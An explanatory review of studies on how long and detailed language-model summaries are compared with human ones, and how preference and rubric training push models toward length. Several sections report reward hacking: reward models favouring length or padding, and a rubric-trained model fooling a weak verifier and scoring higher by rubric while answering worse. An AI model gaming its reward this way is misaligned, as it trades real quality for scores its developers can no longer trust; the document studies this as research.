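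Wikipedia's summaries include a lot of detail, so a model can write less than Wikipedia and still write more than a particular reader needs. Wikipedia's summary of *Carmilla*, a short vampire novel, mentions that an old portrait matches the title character "down to the mole on her neck". Qwen 2.5 7B, given the full text, summarised the book in fewer than 180 words and left out the portrait, which might suit someone deciding whether to read it. The summary was still inaccurate despite its brevity, as it said a general had hunted vampires for over a century.

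The two models that wrote longer summaries than humans seem to have done so in different ways. Hicke and colleagues used another model to match each summary sentence to the chapters it described. The human summaries, from Wikipedia, skipped 22% of chapters and averaged 2.6 sentences about each chapter. GPT 5.4 was the only model to skip fewer chapters (17%), and it averaged 4.3 sentences per chapter, as one would expect of an exhaustive summary. Llama 4 Scout wrote the longest summaries, with 3.9 sentences per chapter, but skipped 35% of chapters. These figures include the title-only prompts, where models were more likely to skip chapters.

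*Gavel* (2026), a study of summaries of 100 legal cases, also singles out an OpenAI model, GPT-5, which often wrote more than 900 words even for the shorter cases (32,000 to 128,000 tokens of documents). Its summaries of these cases were substantially longer than the human ones. On cases of 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, every model wrote much less than the humans.

*Gavel* also measured how much of each summary matched nothing on a checklist of key items. Summaries by GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 had more unmatched material than the human summaries did, and those by all the other models had less. This is some of the most direct evidence that models include too much, but it applies to only two of the models. The unmatched material isn't necessarily useless, since the human summaries had some too.

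### What accounts for the differences

A model's size explains little about how long its summaries are. Three versions of Qwen 3.5 with 9, 27 and 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaged 591, 469 and 506 tokens on the novels. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote more than the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 696 tokens to 451. On YapBench's short questions, smaller models often wrote more than larger ones. GPT-5 scored 101, while GPT-5 mini scored 251 and GPT-5 nano 175.

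The developer seems to matter more. OpenAI's gpt-oss, GPT-5 and GPT 5.4 all wrote longer summaries than people did, in three separate studies. It's less clear that the company's earlier models included so much. In *SAUCE*, Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026) asked four models for 200-word summaries of phone conversations and checked how many of the most important facts each included. GPT-4o included fewer than DeepSeek-R1 and even the much smaller Mistral 7B, because it tended to compress specific events into general statements while the other two kept the original wording. OpenAI's models may have started including more after GPT-4o, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

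A model's brevity in conversation also doesn't reliably predict how long its summaries will be. GPT-5.2 had the ninth-lowest score on YapBench, yet GPT 5.4, a later model in the same series, wrote the second-longest summaries of novels. OpenAI may have changed its defaults, but it seems at least as likely that answering a trivial question briefly and deciding what to leave out of a 400-page book are different skills.

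Much of the apparent conflict between the studies may come from differences in source length. The table lists their results from the shortest sources to the longest.

| Study | Source | Average length compared with human summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and Ke | Abstracts, 192 words on average | All five models longer, Gemma 3 only slightly |
| *Gavel* | Legal cases, 32,000–128,000 tokens | GPT-5 much longer, others closer to human length |
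| Hicke and colleagues | Novels, 147,000 tokens on average | Two models longer, seven shorter |
| *Gavel* | Legal cases, 256,000 and 512,000 tokens | All models much shorter |

One possible explanation is that people adjust the length of a summary to the source more than models do. If a model has a habitual length, its summaries will be longer than a human's one-line note but shorter than a human summary of a huge case file. *Gavel* supports this best because it compares the same models on the same kind of document. The rest of the pattern could come from differences in the tasks and prompts. The quality of model summaries also seems to fall further behind that of human ones as the source gets longer, at least for science articles. Liu and colleagues found that the human lead on informativeness, rated on a five-point scale, grew from 0.18 points for the shortest third of the papers to 0.54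 for the longest.

This would also mean that the usual complaint about exhaustive summaries depends on what people summarise. Someone who pastes in emails and short articles could reasonably find a model long-winded, while a lawyer with a 500,000-token case file could find the same model's summaries too thin.

The effect of the prompt is harder to isolate. Lyu and Ke always supplied a word count and Hicke and colleagues never did, so neither study shows how asking for a certain length changes the summary. General advice about writing summaries had a small, inconsistent effect on length. Giving the models Wikipedia's guidelines made their summaries of novels 13% longer when they had the full text and 8% shorter when they had only the title. Sung and colleagues found that varying the prompt made little difference to overall quality when no topic was specified.

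The claim that leading models put too much into summaries is therefore well supported for gpt-oss on abstracts and for GPT-5 on the shorter legal cases, and plausible for GPT 5.4 on novels. It doesn't hold for large chat models in general, since most of those that summarised novels wrote less than Wikipedia's editors, and a version of Claude Sonnet was as concise as medical experts.

Even the findings about particular models may become outdated. The newest models in these comparisons date from spring 2026 or earlier, and a developer can change a model's verbosity drastically from one version to the next. On YapBench, GLM-4.5 scored 1,427, GLM-4.6 scored 931, and GLM-4.7 scored 66.

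## What added detail does to human ratings

Adding a true sentence to a finished summary can't lower its coverage, because it removes none of the key facts. But models usually write a long summary from scratch, and it may omit facts that a short one would have kept. Only ratings of real summaries can show whether longer ones cover more in practice, and whether people rate them lower for the extra detail.

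### Length and coverage

*The Summary Loop* (Laban, Hsi and colleagues, 2021) reported a correlation of 0.56 between the length of news summaries and their coverage, which was scored automatically. A program blanked out every occurrence of 15 words that were common in an article but rare in others. A language model then read the summary and tried to fill in the blanks, and coverage was the share it got right. With no summary, the model filled 33% of the blanks correctly. A headline of about 10 words raised this to 48%, and a summary of about 46 words raised it to 73%.

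People wrote all of these summaries, which averaged between 10 and 46 words depending on the collection. A summary that short usually lacks some important points, so another sentence has a good chance of adding one. A chat model's 400-word summary of the same article probably covers the main points already, so another sentence would add only a minor fact, like the forklift driver in the ammonia example.

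Even among short summaries, length accounts for only about 31% of the variation in coverage (a correlation of 0.56). The first 46 words of an article matched the longest human summaries in average length, but let the model fill only 65% of the blanks, compared with 73% for the human summaries. The gains from added length may also shrink quickly. In an example from Laban and colleagues, who trained a system to write summaries within a length limit, raising the limit from 10 to 24 words added 0.11 to the coverage score, while raising it from 24 to 45 added only 0.06.

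The measure also credits keywords whether or not a reader needs them. If "peas" were one of the blanked words in the warehouse report, mentioning the peas would probably raise a summary's coverage.

*Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), which scores sets of short argument summaries, notes that a system can reach high coverage by producing many redundant ones.

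### Longer summaries that covered less

In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the human summaries were shorter than the models' but more informative. The sources were Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles about the same event, recorded conference talks, and EU laws in 24 languages. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5.

For each of 1,820 sources, three people rated all six summaries, producing more than 32,000 scores for each of the four qualities. To qualify, raters had to score 20 sets of summaries much as an expert had, and only 167 of 787 candidates passed.

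The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than every model's summaries on the five-point scales for informativeness and faithfulness. The summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human ones on coherence.

The models and the human writers scored about the same on conciseness. Only Gemini's scores differed significantly from the human writers', probably in Gemini's favour, since LLM judges rated its summaries 0.18 points more concise. On a subset of 120 sources, the models' average score was 0.05 to 0.10 points higher than the human writers' on four of the five kinds of source, and 0.07 points lower on news articles.

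On all five kinds of source, the human summaries were shorter than the models' relative to the source's length. The reported gaps range from 0.03 to 0.20 of that length, but their size is less reliable than their direction. The models could write at most 1,024 tokens, only 1% or 2% of a 100,000-character novel, so even a gap of 0.03 looks too large for the longest sources.

All five models were significantly behind on informativeness despite their longer summaries, which suggests that longer summaries don't reliably cover more. The models may have chosen less important points, and their sentences may have contained less information. Liu and colleagues found that the models used simpler sentences and attached fewer modifiers to each noun, so some of the extra length may come from using more words to say the same thing rather than from extra detail.

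Oddly, raters found the longer summaries about as concise. The guidelines may explain part of this, since raters had to judge whether a summary avoided "unnecessary repetition and verbosity". A minor but true fact, stated once and briefly, isn't obviously repetitive or verbose. The tie is therefore better evidence that the models avoided padding and repetition than that they avoided exhaustive detail.

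The human summaries came from existing collections, so their writers had not worked from the models' prompts. To check whether this mattered, Liu and colleagues gave those prompts to 81 new writers, who had up to two hours for each summary and couldn't use AI. With the new summaries, the human lead in informativeness grew on every kind of source, rising from 0.34 to 0.43 points on scientific papers, for example.

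These results compare different writers, so they show that a longer summary by one writer can cover less than a shorter one by another, but not what happens when the same writer includes more. Two smaller experiments in the paper come closer to testing that, and both hint at the expected trade-off between informativeness and conciseness. In the first, the models listed the three to five most important claims in the source, with evidence for each, before writing. The human summaries' win rate on informativeness fell from 71% to 66%, so the models closed some of the gap, but the human win rate on conciseness rose from 49% to 54%.

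In the second experiment, the models checked a draft for errors and missing claims, then revised it. The human win rate fell from 71% to 69% on informativeness and rose from 49% to 56% on conciseness. The lower human win rate on informativeness means that the models did slightly better on it, although Liu and colleagues suggest that revision made the summaries less informative by removing content the model was unsure about. With only 120 sources, changes of a few points could easily be due to chance.

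### Rating coverage and surplus separately

Testing the third claim, that extra material lowers relevance, requires studies in which people rate the same summaries separately for what they include and for what they should have left out. Few such studies exist, and most are in medicine. The second score is usually called conciseness. Some studies don't measure surplus material. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), for example, physicians rated 99 pairs of one-sentence summaries for accuracy, completeness and clinical utility.

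The clearest trade-off between completeness and conciseness comes from a Dutch hospital, where physicians wrote more exhaustive summaries than the AI did. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared a physician's summary with one by GPT-4o for each of 292 patients. Discharge summaries tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. Two clinicians rated each pair without knowing which was which. Completeness meant including every clinically relevant event and decision, and conciseness meant staying focused "without unnecessary detail or redundancy".

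The physicians' summaries had a median of 5.0 for completeness and 4.5 for conciseness. GPT-4o's medians were the reverse, 4.5 and 5.0. The prompt probably contributed to this difference, because it instructed the model to leave out routine and non-critical details. A one-line request to a chat model includes no such instruction, so these ratings don't show how GPT-4o summarizes by default.

In *CASESUMM* (Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of US Supreme Court opinions did well both at including all the relevant information and at excluding the irrelevant. Law students ranked five summaries of each opinion separately on these two criteria. The other four were the official summary, which a Court attorney writes and the Justices approve, one each from the legal information services Westlaw and Oyez, and one from a small Mistral model trained on official summaries.

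The official summaries were the longest on average but ranked no higher than GPT-4 Turbo's on either question, so greater length again did not bring better coverage. Being very short did seem to hurt, since Westlaw's summaries, at about 150 words, ranked below average for including what was relevant. The students covered only 33 cases, and the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a rank or more.

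*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's notes were rated lower than physicians' own notes for both completeness and "curation", presumably how well a note selects its content. Three emergency physicians rated notes on 50 patients who were moving from the emergency department to a ward. The model, a version of Llama 2 trained for this task, scored 4.00 for completeness against the physicians' 4.16, and 4.24 for curation against their 4.76.

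In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, the version of Claude Sonnet that matched the experts on conciseness scored 8.40 out of 10 for completeness. The experts scored 8.86, a difference that could be due to chance.

The table compares model and human summaries in the studies that rated both qualities.

| Study | Model | Coverage | Avoiding surplus |
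|---|---|---|---|
| Mehri and colleagues | GPT-4o | Model lower | Model better |
| Heddaya and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Model at least equal to official summaries | Model at least equal to official summaries |
| Hartman and colleagues | Llama 2, trained for the task | Model lower | Model worse |
| *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* | Claude Sonnet | No clear difference | Tie |
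| *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* | GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 | Models lower | Models worse |
| Liu and colleagues | Five models from 2026 | Models lower | About equal |

None of these comparisons showed a model ahead on coverage and behind on relevance, the pattern the usual account predicts. In several, the two scores moved together. This also happened in *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025), where a clinician scored summaries by several models and conciseness broadly followed completeness. Llama's output was often repetitive or irrelevant, while GPT-4 and Gemini captured most of the information available in the notes.

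This is compatible with the trade-off. A skilled writer can include more relevant information and less irrelevant information than an unskilled one, but either could still cover more of what's relevant by writing more. Differences in skill between writers can therefore hide the trade-off that each writer faces. There is a hint of this trade-off in the court study, where summaries that shared more wording with the long official ones tended to rank higher for including relevant information and lower for excluding irrelevant information.

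A better test would add true but minor details to a summary and have people rate both versions for coverage and relevance. None of these studies did that, so they provide little direct evidence of how large the effect is. The third claim is still plausible, and it is true almost by definition where the instructions penalise excess.

### Other reasons for a low relevance score

A long summary may get a low relevance score for reasons other than its length. Few studies have tried to trace a low score to surplus detail, apart from work on rubric training, where researchers have reported losses of relevance. *Attention Optimization for Abstractive Document Summarization* (2019) is an early attempt, from before chat models. Three people scored two systems' summaries of 100 news articles. The older system averaged 2.46 for relevance and the newer one 2.74, and the paper says the older one "generates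 many trivial facts".

That remark came from comparing example summaries, not from reasons the raters gave. The paper defined relevance as how much important information a summary contains. Under that definition, trivial facts lower relevance only if they take up space that could have gone to the main points.

A model may pick the wrong things to include in a summary. *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information* tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 on the records of intensive care patients. Doctors marked the events they considered important, and no model's summaries included more than 40% of them. A rater who gives such a summary a low score may be reacting to the missing events rather than the unneeded material, and cutting that material would not restore the events.

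Errors can also lower a score, and they often occur alongside wordiness. In early 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) had Amazon Web Services test Llama 2 on summarising submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. According to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024), five ASIC employees assessed human and AI summaries without knowing that AI had written any of them. The human summaries scored 61 out of 75 and the AI summaries scored 35.

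The assessors called the AI's output "wordy and pointless" at times and said it included irrelevant information. These are close to the usual complaints about exhaustive summaries, but the assessors also said it missed key points, contained false statements and gave prominence to odd things. A news story quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* lists the criteria as coherence, length, references to ASIC, references to regulation, and identifying recommendations. Three of the five reward finding specific content, so omissions could have lowered the AI's scores more than wordiness did. The model, Llama 2, was also not a leading one even then, and the testers spent only a week improving its prompts.

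A summary may also contain the right facts in an order that makes them easy to miss. The models in the study by Liu and colleagues followed the order of the source more closely than the human writers did, which could leave an important late development near the end. Raters tended to find the models' summaries more coherent, which suggests that poor order wasn't a major problem, but the coherence score mostly measured readability and might not reflect a crucial fact being in the wrong place.

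Finally, the low score may come from how relevance is defined. *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022) scored relevance as the percentage of a reference summary's main ideas that a model's summary contained, so a low score can only mean that main ideas are missing. If the definition also penalises excess, as the rubric by Haldar and colleagues does, a low score alone doesn't show whether the summary left out ideas or included too much.

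A conciseness score can be just as ambiguous. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents a rating form for summaries of medical records. A summary gets the top score for succinctness if it expresses every assertion in the fewest possible words without redundancy. Under that wording, a summary could get the top score even if it included assertions the reader didn't need.

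The headache study avoided much of this confusion by having its raters deduct points separately for excessive length, unnecessary information and repetition. Claude Sonnet lost no points for excessive length.

### What surplus detail costs readers

Surplus detail takes time to read and can hide what matters. At 240 words a minute, a typical reading speed, 240 unneeded words add a minute. That is minor for someone reading a single summary, but a doctor who reads 30 such summaries in a shift would lose half an hour.

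The evidence on harm suggests that omissions are usually worse than unneeded detail. The physicians in the study by Hartman and colleagues rated how much each fault could endanger a patient if nobody corrected the note, from 1 (life-threatening) to 5 (no risk). The model's notes averaged 4.20 for poor completeness and 4.82 for poor curation. Physicians gave a 2 in 13 of 150 ratings for completeness, but only one rating was that low for curation. These ratings are expert guesses rather than observations of what doctors missed, and a long note might do more harm on a busy ward than a reviewer reading it carefully would expect.

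The Dutch results fit the same pattern. Mehri and colleagues added together scores for completeness, correctness and conciseness, and the median total was 14 out of 15 for both the physicians' summaries and GPT-4o's. But both reviewers said they would trust the physician's summary for routine use in 95.5% of cases, compared with 85.3% for GPT-4o's. Correctness scores were similar, so GPT-4o's less complete summaries may have lost trust because of what they left out. The total gave conciseness and completeness equal weight, and the reviewers may not have.

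Lawyers may have similar priorities. Heddaya and colleagues considered comprehensiveness more valuable than concision for a legal professional doing research. Someone deciding whether to read an opinion at all might prefer concision.

A bad summary can also take more time than it saves. The ASIC assessors generally agreed that the AI summaries could create extra work, because staff would have to check the facts or because the original document presented the information better. Neither reason is specific to surplus detail, although a longer summary gives staff more claims to check. Government staff were more positive in a separate trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence in the public sector* reports that the main finding was a perceived improvement in efficiency and quality for tasks including summarising. Perceived savings may not match real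 ones, since someone who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice what it left out.

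## How training on human preferences favours longer summaries

The argument that training on human preferences makes summaries longer has three premises, each open to an objection:

1. People comparing two summaries mind a missing fact more than an unneeded one, so the longer summary tends to win. But it may win because it is better.
2. A reward model that learns from these choices scores longer summaries higher. But it could learn what made those summaries better, and ignore length itself.
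3. Reinforcement learning then makes the model write longer summaries. But a model can also raise its score in other ways, and developers can cap or penalise length.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

The argument goes back to an early OpenAI experiment, reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers started with a supervised model trained to imitate the summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts. They then trained it further with a reward model fitted to hired labellers' choices between pairs of summaries. The task limited summaries to 48 tokens, and the users' own summaries, which served as references, were 24 to 48 tokens long.

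After this training, the models tended to write summaries near the upper length limit. Stiennon and colleagues attribute this to the labellers, who preferred longer summaries within the allowed range. The labellers chose the larger model's summaries over the references roughly 70% of the time.

To find out how much of this was due to length, Stiennon and colleagues estimated how often the model would win if both summaries were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression, a formula for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to the labellers' choices. Its inputs were the source of each summary (a particular model or the references) and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. This adds a length term to the usual formula for fitting reward models, so the chance that a labeller prefers summary A to summary B is

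1 / (1 + e^−(*q*A − *q*B + *b* × log(*L*A / *L*B))),

where *q* is the quality of each source, *L* is the length of each summary, and *b* is how much length matters. For two summaries of equal length, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so only the difference in quality remains. For example, if *b* were 1 and the model's summaries were 25% longer than the references, the correction would reduce a 70% win rate to 65%.

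The actual correction had about that effect, leaving the larger model with a win rate of around 65%. Length accounted for about a third of its improvement over the supervised model of the same size.

Even that third isn't necessarily bias. If a summary wins because it includes a key fact, and that fact also makes it longer, the regression may count the win as an effect of length.

Labellers rated the first three sentences of news articles 6.23 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.54 for the human-written highlights. The three sentences were about 50% longer, and a similar correction for length reduced their score to 5.68, removing about four fifths of their advantage. But when Stiennon and colleagues examined the 20 cases where the highlights scored furthest below the three sentences, they found that 13 of the highlights had left out a key point, so at least some of the preference for longer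 text was a reasonable response to omissions.

### Why raters might forgive surplus detail

The labellers also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The models trained on preferences beat the supervised ones on all four, especially coverage. Stiennon and colleagues report that coverage "correlates strongly" with overall quality across models, but give no coefficient.

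This correlation is weak evidence that the labellers cared most about coverage. Their guidelines defined overall quality as how well a summary represents the post, which is close to the definition of coverage. A better model may also score well on both without one causing the other. None of the four scores specifically measured excess detail.

The instructions for comparing summaries listed conciseness fifth of six qualities, after essence, clarity, accuracy and purpose, and told labellers to give more weight to those near the top. Labellers who preferred summaries that included more may simply have been following the instructions. The instructions were reasonable for this task, since a 48-token summary takes little time to read.

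One test gives better evidence that omissions matter more than unneeded facts. People edited summaries to improve them, and others compared each edited version with the original. These judges preferred the edited version 89% of the time when it was longer, but only 76% when it was shorter. The additions may have been bigger improvements than the cuts, but the gap is what we would expect if people notice a missing fact more readily than an unneeded one.

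Comparing summaries side by side could itself produce this asymmetry. In the ammonia example, a rater who sees both summaries learns from Summary B that the gas alarm didn't sound, and can then notice that Summary A doesn't mention it. A manager who receives only Summary A doesn't have that clue. The rater also has to read both summaries whichever one they prefer, while a manager would save time with the shorter one.

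### Judging a summary by its own budget

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that summarises short passages of a book and then summarises those summaries. The researchers employed many of the same labellers as the Reddit experiment, but changed the question to "how good is this summary, given that it is X words long?"

If one summary had 100 tokens and the other 200, labellers had to imagine that each writer had been given exactly that many tokens, and decide who had used them better. The guidelines' definition of coverage penalised small, unnecessary details as well as important omissions.

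Wu and colleagues found that length had an "insignificant effect on summary quality" under these rules, but they don't give a figure. The models could write up to 128, 192 or 384 tokens, depending on the stage, and didn't often reach the limit.

This suggests that training on preferences doesn't have to reward length. It's less clear that the budget instruction was responsible, because no comparison group judged the same summaries without it. Labellers had also written example summaries of varying lengths so that the model would try different lengths.

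Budget-relative rating doesn't identify the right length. A 100-token summary and a 200-token one can both use their budgets perfectly, so the developer or user still has to choose between them. It also didn't teach the model to select important information well. Labellers reported that the book summaries often contained disjointed, unimportant details instead.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

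A reward model can exaggerate its raters' preference for length, though only slightly in the Reddit experiment. When both summaries came from the larger supervised model, labellers chose the longer one 57% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 60% of the time. For news summaries, the figures were 62% and 65%.

When an improved summary was shorter than the original, the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time (66% in the paper's appendix), while people preferred it 76% of the time. The model did as well as people when the improved summary was longer.

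The smaller reward model also rewarded padding. For posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories, it usually scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added at the end, although the posters weren't asking for advice. The larger model scored the padded version higher only about a quarter of the time.

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues found much stronger effects in question answering and conversation, though they didn't test summaries. They used three sets of preferences: people's choices between answers to general questions, upvotes on technical answers, and automatically generated preferences between replies in a conversation. They trained a reward model on each set, then used it to train a model with 7 billion parameters.

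| | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after standard training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The preference data favoured longer responses only slightly, but the reward models' scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs. Their few confident predictions mostly followed length, even when that led to the wrong choice. Length is easy to learn, so a reward model may rely on it when it fails to learn what else the raters liked.

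Training against these reward models increased the average length of answers to general questions from 100 tokens to 230. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues grouped responses into 20-token bands and compared rewards within each band. For general questions, almost none of the gain in reward remained.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length, which was longer than the model's usual output. The resulting models beat the starting model about as often as models with standard training did. LLMs imitating human raters picked the winners, and they may also have favoured longer outputs.

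But that bias can't be the whole explanation. For general questions, the longest of eight responses from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. Training on length alone produced shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, that won 56% of the time. The training must have changed more than length, perhaps by making the answers more descriptive.

The most obvious remedy is to balance the data so that longer responses win no more often than shorter ones. This worked well for technical questions: the trained model wrote shorter answers than it had before training and beat the standard version 57% of the time. For general questions, balancing left the reward model little better than chance at predicting people's choices. For conversations, it barely reduced the correlation with length.

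### Whether newer corrections work

Length bias has persisted in later models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, particularly length, as the most common form of reward hacking. Reward hacking means raising the training score while moving away from the quality the score was meant to measure. The recent experiments below mostly use questions and general chat, so they show what can happen in preference training but not how much it lengthens summaries.

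Some newer reward models are biased against longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on maths problems. For each problem, they had a correct answer, an incorrect one of similar length, and a wordier version of the correct answer. The wordier versions averaged 477 words, and the original correct answers 171. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whichever version it is shown. The oldest model preferred the correct answer more often when it was wordy, while several newer ones preferred it less often. The developers of those newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, which may have caused the opposite bias.

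A bias can also change direction from one task to another. One of the newer models that penalised wordy maths answers still tended to score longer responses higher on a general benchmark. The correlation between length and score was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the oldest model. This tendency may be legitimate if the longer responses in the benchmark were better.

Fein and colleagues' own correction removes the part of a reward model's internal activity that distinguishes wordy answers from concise ones. It reduced the oldest model's correlation from 0.61 to 0.07 with little loss of accuracy. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fits a curve to the relationship between length and reward, because earlier methods often assumed the relationship was linear.

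A correction for length bias may look successful on average but still fail in use. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested a published method on five reward models in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Across all prompts together, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same general chat prompt, the four newer models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and three of them were more biased by length than before. Developers often use reward models to choose between responses to the same prompt, so the second result matters more.

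Penalising length during training can also make a model less accurate and more confident. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a length penalty, its responses shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty had neither effect. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it. A summariser trained with a similar penalty might cut a "probably" before it cut an unneeded fact, but the experiment didn't test that.

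Preference training tends to lengthen responses, but a better-designed reward can prevent this without giving up the improvement in quality. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's chat responses, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Rescaling the rewards to discourage unnecessary length kept the average at 1,178, and the model's score on a chat benchmark still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

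### Bias or a real preference for information

Raters may prefer a longer summary because they value the information it adds, which is not a length bias. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that raters may unconsciously associate length with quality, which would be a bias. A preference for the longer of two ordinary summaries could reflect either.

An experiment can separate length bias from a preference for information by changing length and content independently. Raters have a length bias if they prefer Summary A after it has been padded to twenty sentences, and they value the information if they prefer a version of the same length that mentions the silent alarm.

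*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) applied this idea to chat responses rated by LLMs. It divided quality into "desirability", which doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which does. According to Borisov and colleagues, who review this work, longer responses won mainly because they contained more information, though human raters may judge differently.

A preference for exhaustive detail is harder to classify. A rater who prefers Summary B because it mentions the frozen peas is rewarding added content as well as length, even though the managers don't need that detail. Correcting for length can't help here, because it penalises a sentence about the peas about as much as an equally long one about the alarm.

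The length limit in the Reddit experiment made this less of a problem, because details added to such short summaries are often important. The labellers may therefore have helped readers by preferring longer summaries, but they wouldn't necessarily have preferred a 400-word summary to a 200-word one.

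## How training on rubrics rewards inclusion

A reward model fitted to people's choices can learn an unintended preference for length. A rubric states openly what earns credit, but most criteria in the rubrics that researchers have examined reward only what a response includes. The evidence on the effects of training with such rubrics comes almost entirely from small models answering questions, mostly medical ones, so it applies to summaries only indirectly.

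### Adding up the criteria

The usual reward for a response is

weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

A criterion can also describe a fault, and a response then earns the criterion's weight by avoiding that fault. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) calls this kind of sum or average the default way to turn a judge's verdicts into a reward.

Developers have a good reason to reward models for including content. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a paper on reducing false statements in long answers, points out that a reward for avoiding unsupported claims doesn't encourage a model to cover more of what the user asked for. A model could earn that reward in full with a single supported sentence.

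A lot of easy content can outweigh one important point. Suppose the company with the ammonia leak trains a model to summarise incident reports, using the invented rubric below. One candidate is Summary A, and the other is Summary B with every sentence about the valve removed.

| Criterion | Weight | Summary A | Summary B without the valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the leak came from a corroded valve that had missed its inspection | 5 | Met | Not met |
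| Gives the date of the leak | 2 | Met | Met |
| States how many workers went to hospital | 2 | Met | Met |
| States how long the warehouse closed | 2 | Not met | Met |
| States how many people were in the building | 2 | Not met | Met |
| States when the fire engines arrived | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 9/15 = 0.60 | 10/15 = 0.67 |

The summary that leaves out why the ammonia leaked gets the higher reward, even though the managers can't learn the cause from it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses the term "compensation" for responses that miss a critical criterion but make up the loss by meeting easier ones.

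Summary A would beat the cut version of Summary B by 11/17 to 10/17 if the company raised the weight of the cause from 5 to 7, or if it added a criterion of weight 2 that a summary meets by leaving out details the managers don't need. In either case, two more easy criteria of weight 2, such as the injured workers' ages and the time the forklift driver noticed the smell, would put the cut version of Summary B back in front. Some real rubrics have more than 30 criteria, which leaves plenty of room for easy criteria like these.

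### Better by the rubric, worse without it

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large public collection that LLMs helped to write. The medical training set had 12,519 questions and the science set had 19,806.

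Training on rubrics can go wrong because the judge credits criteria that the response doesn't meet, or because the rubric is a poor guide to quality. To separate these problems, Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A verifier is the LLM judge that checks the criteria during training. They used a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, only to evaluate the results. On medical answers that the model wrote before this training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria, and the strong one on 92.1%.

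The weak verifier was easy to fool. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that had just started to earn credit. In the medical run, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak verifier, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. A typical mistake was to credit a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

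The medical run with the strong verifier is therefore the better test of the rubrics themselves. By rubric scores, the run succeeded, even on rubrics the model had not trained on. The model's score on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, rose from 0.21 to 0.32.

The panel then compared the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 questions, with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The same three judges made both comparisons, so differences in judges' capability can't explain the reversal.

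Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

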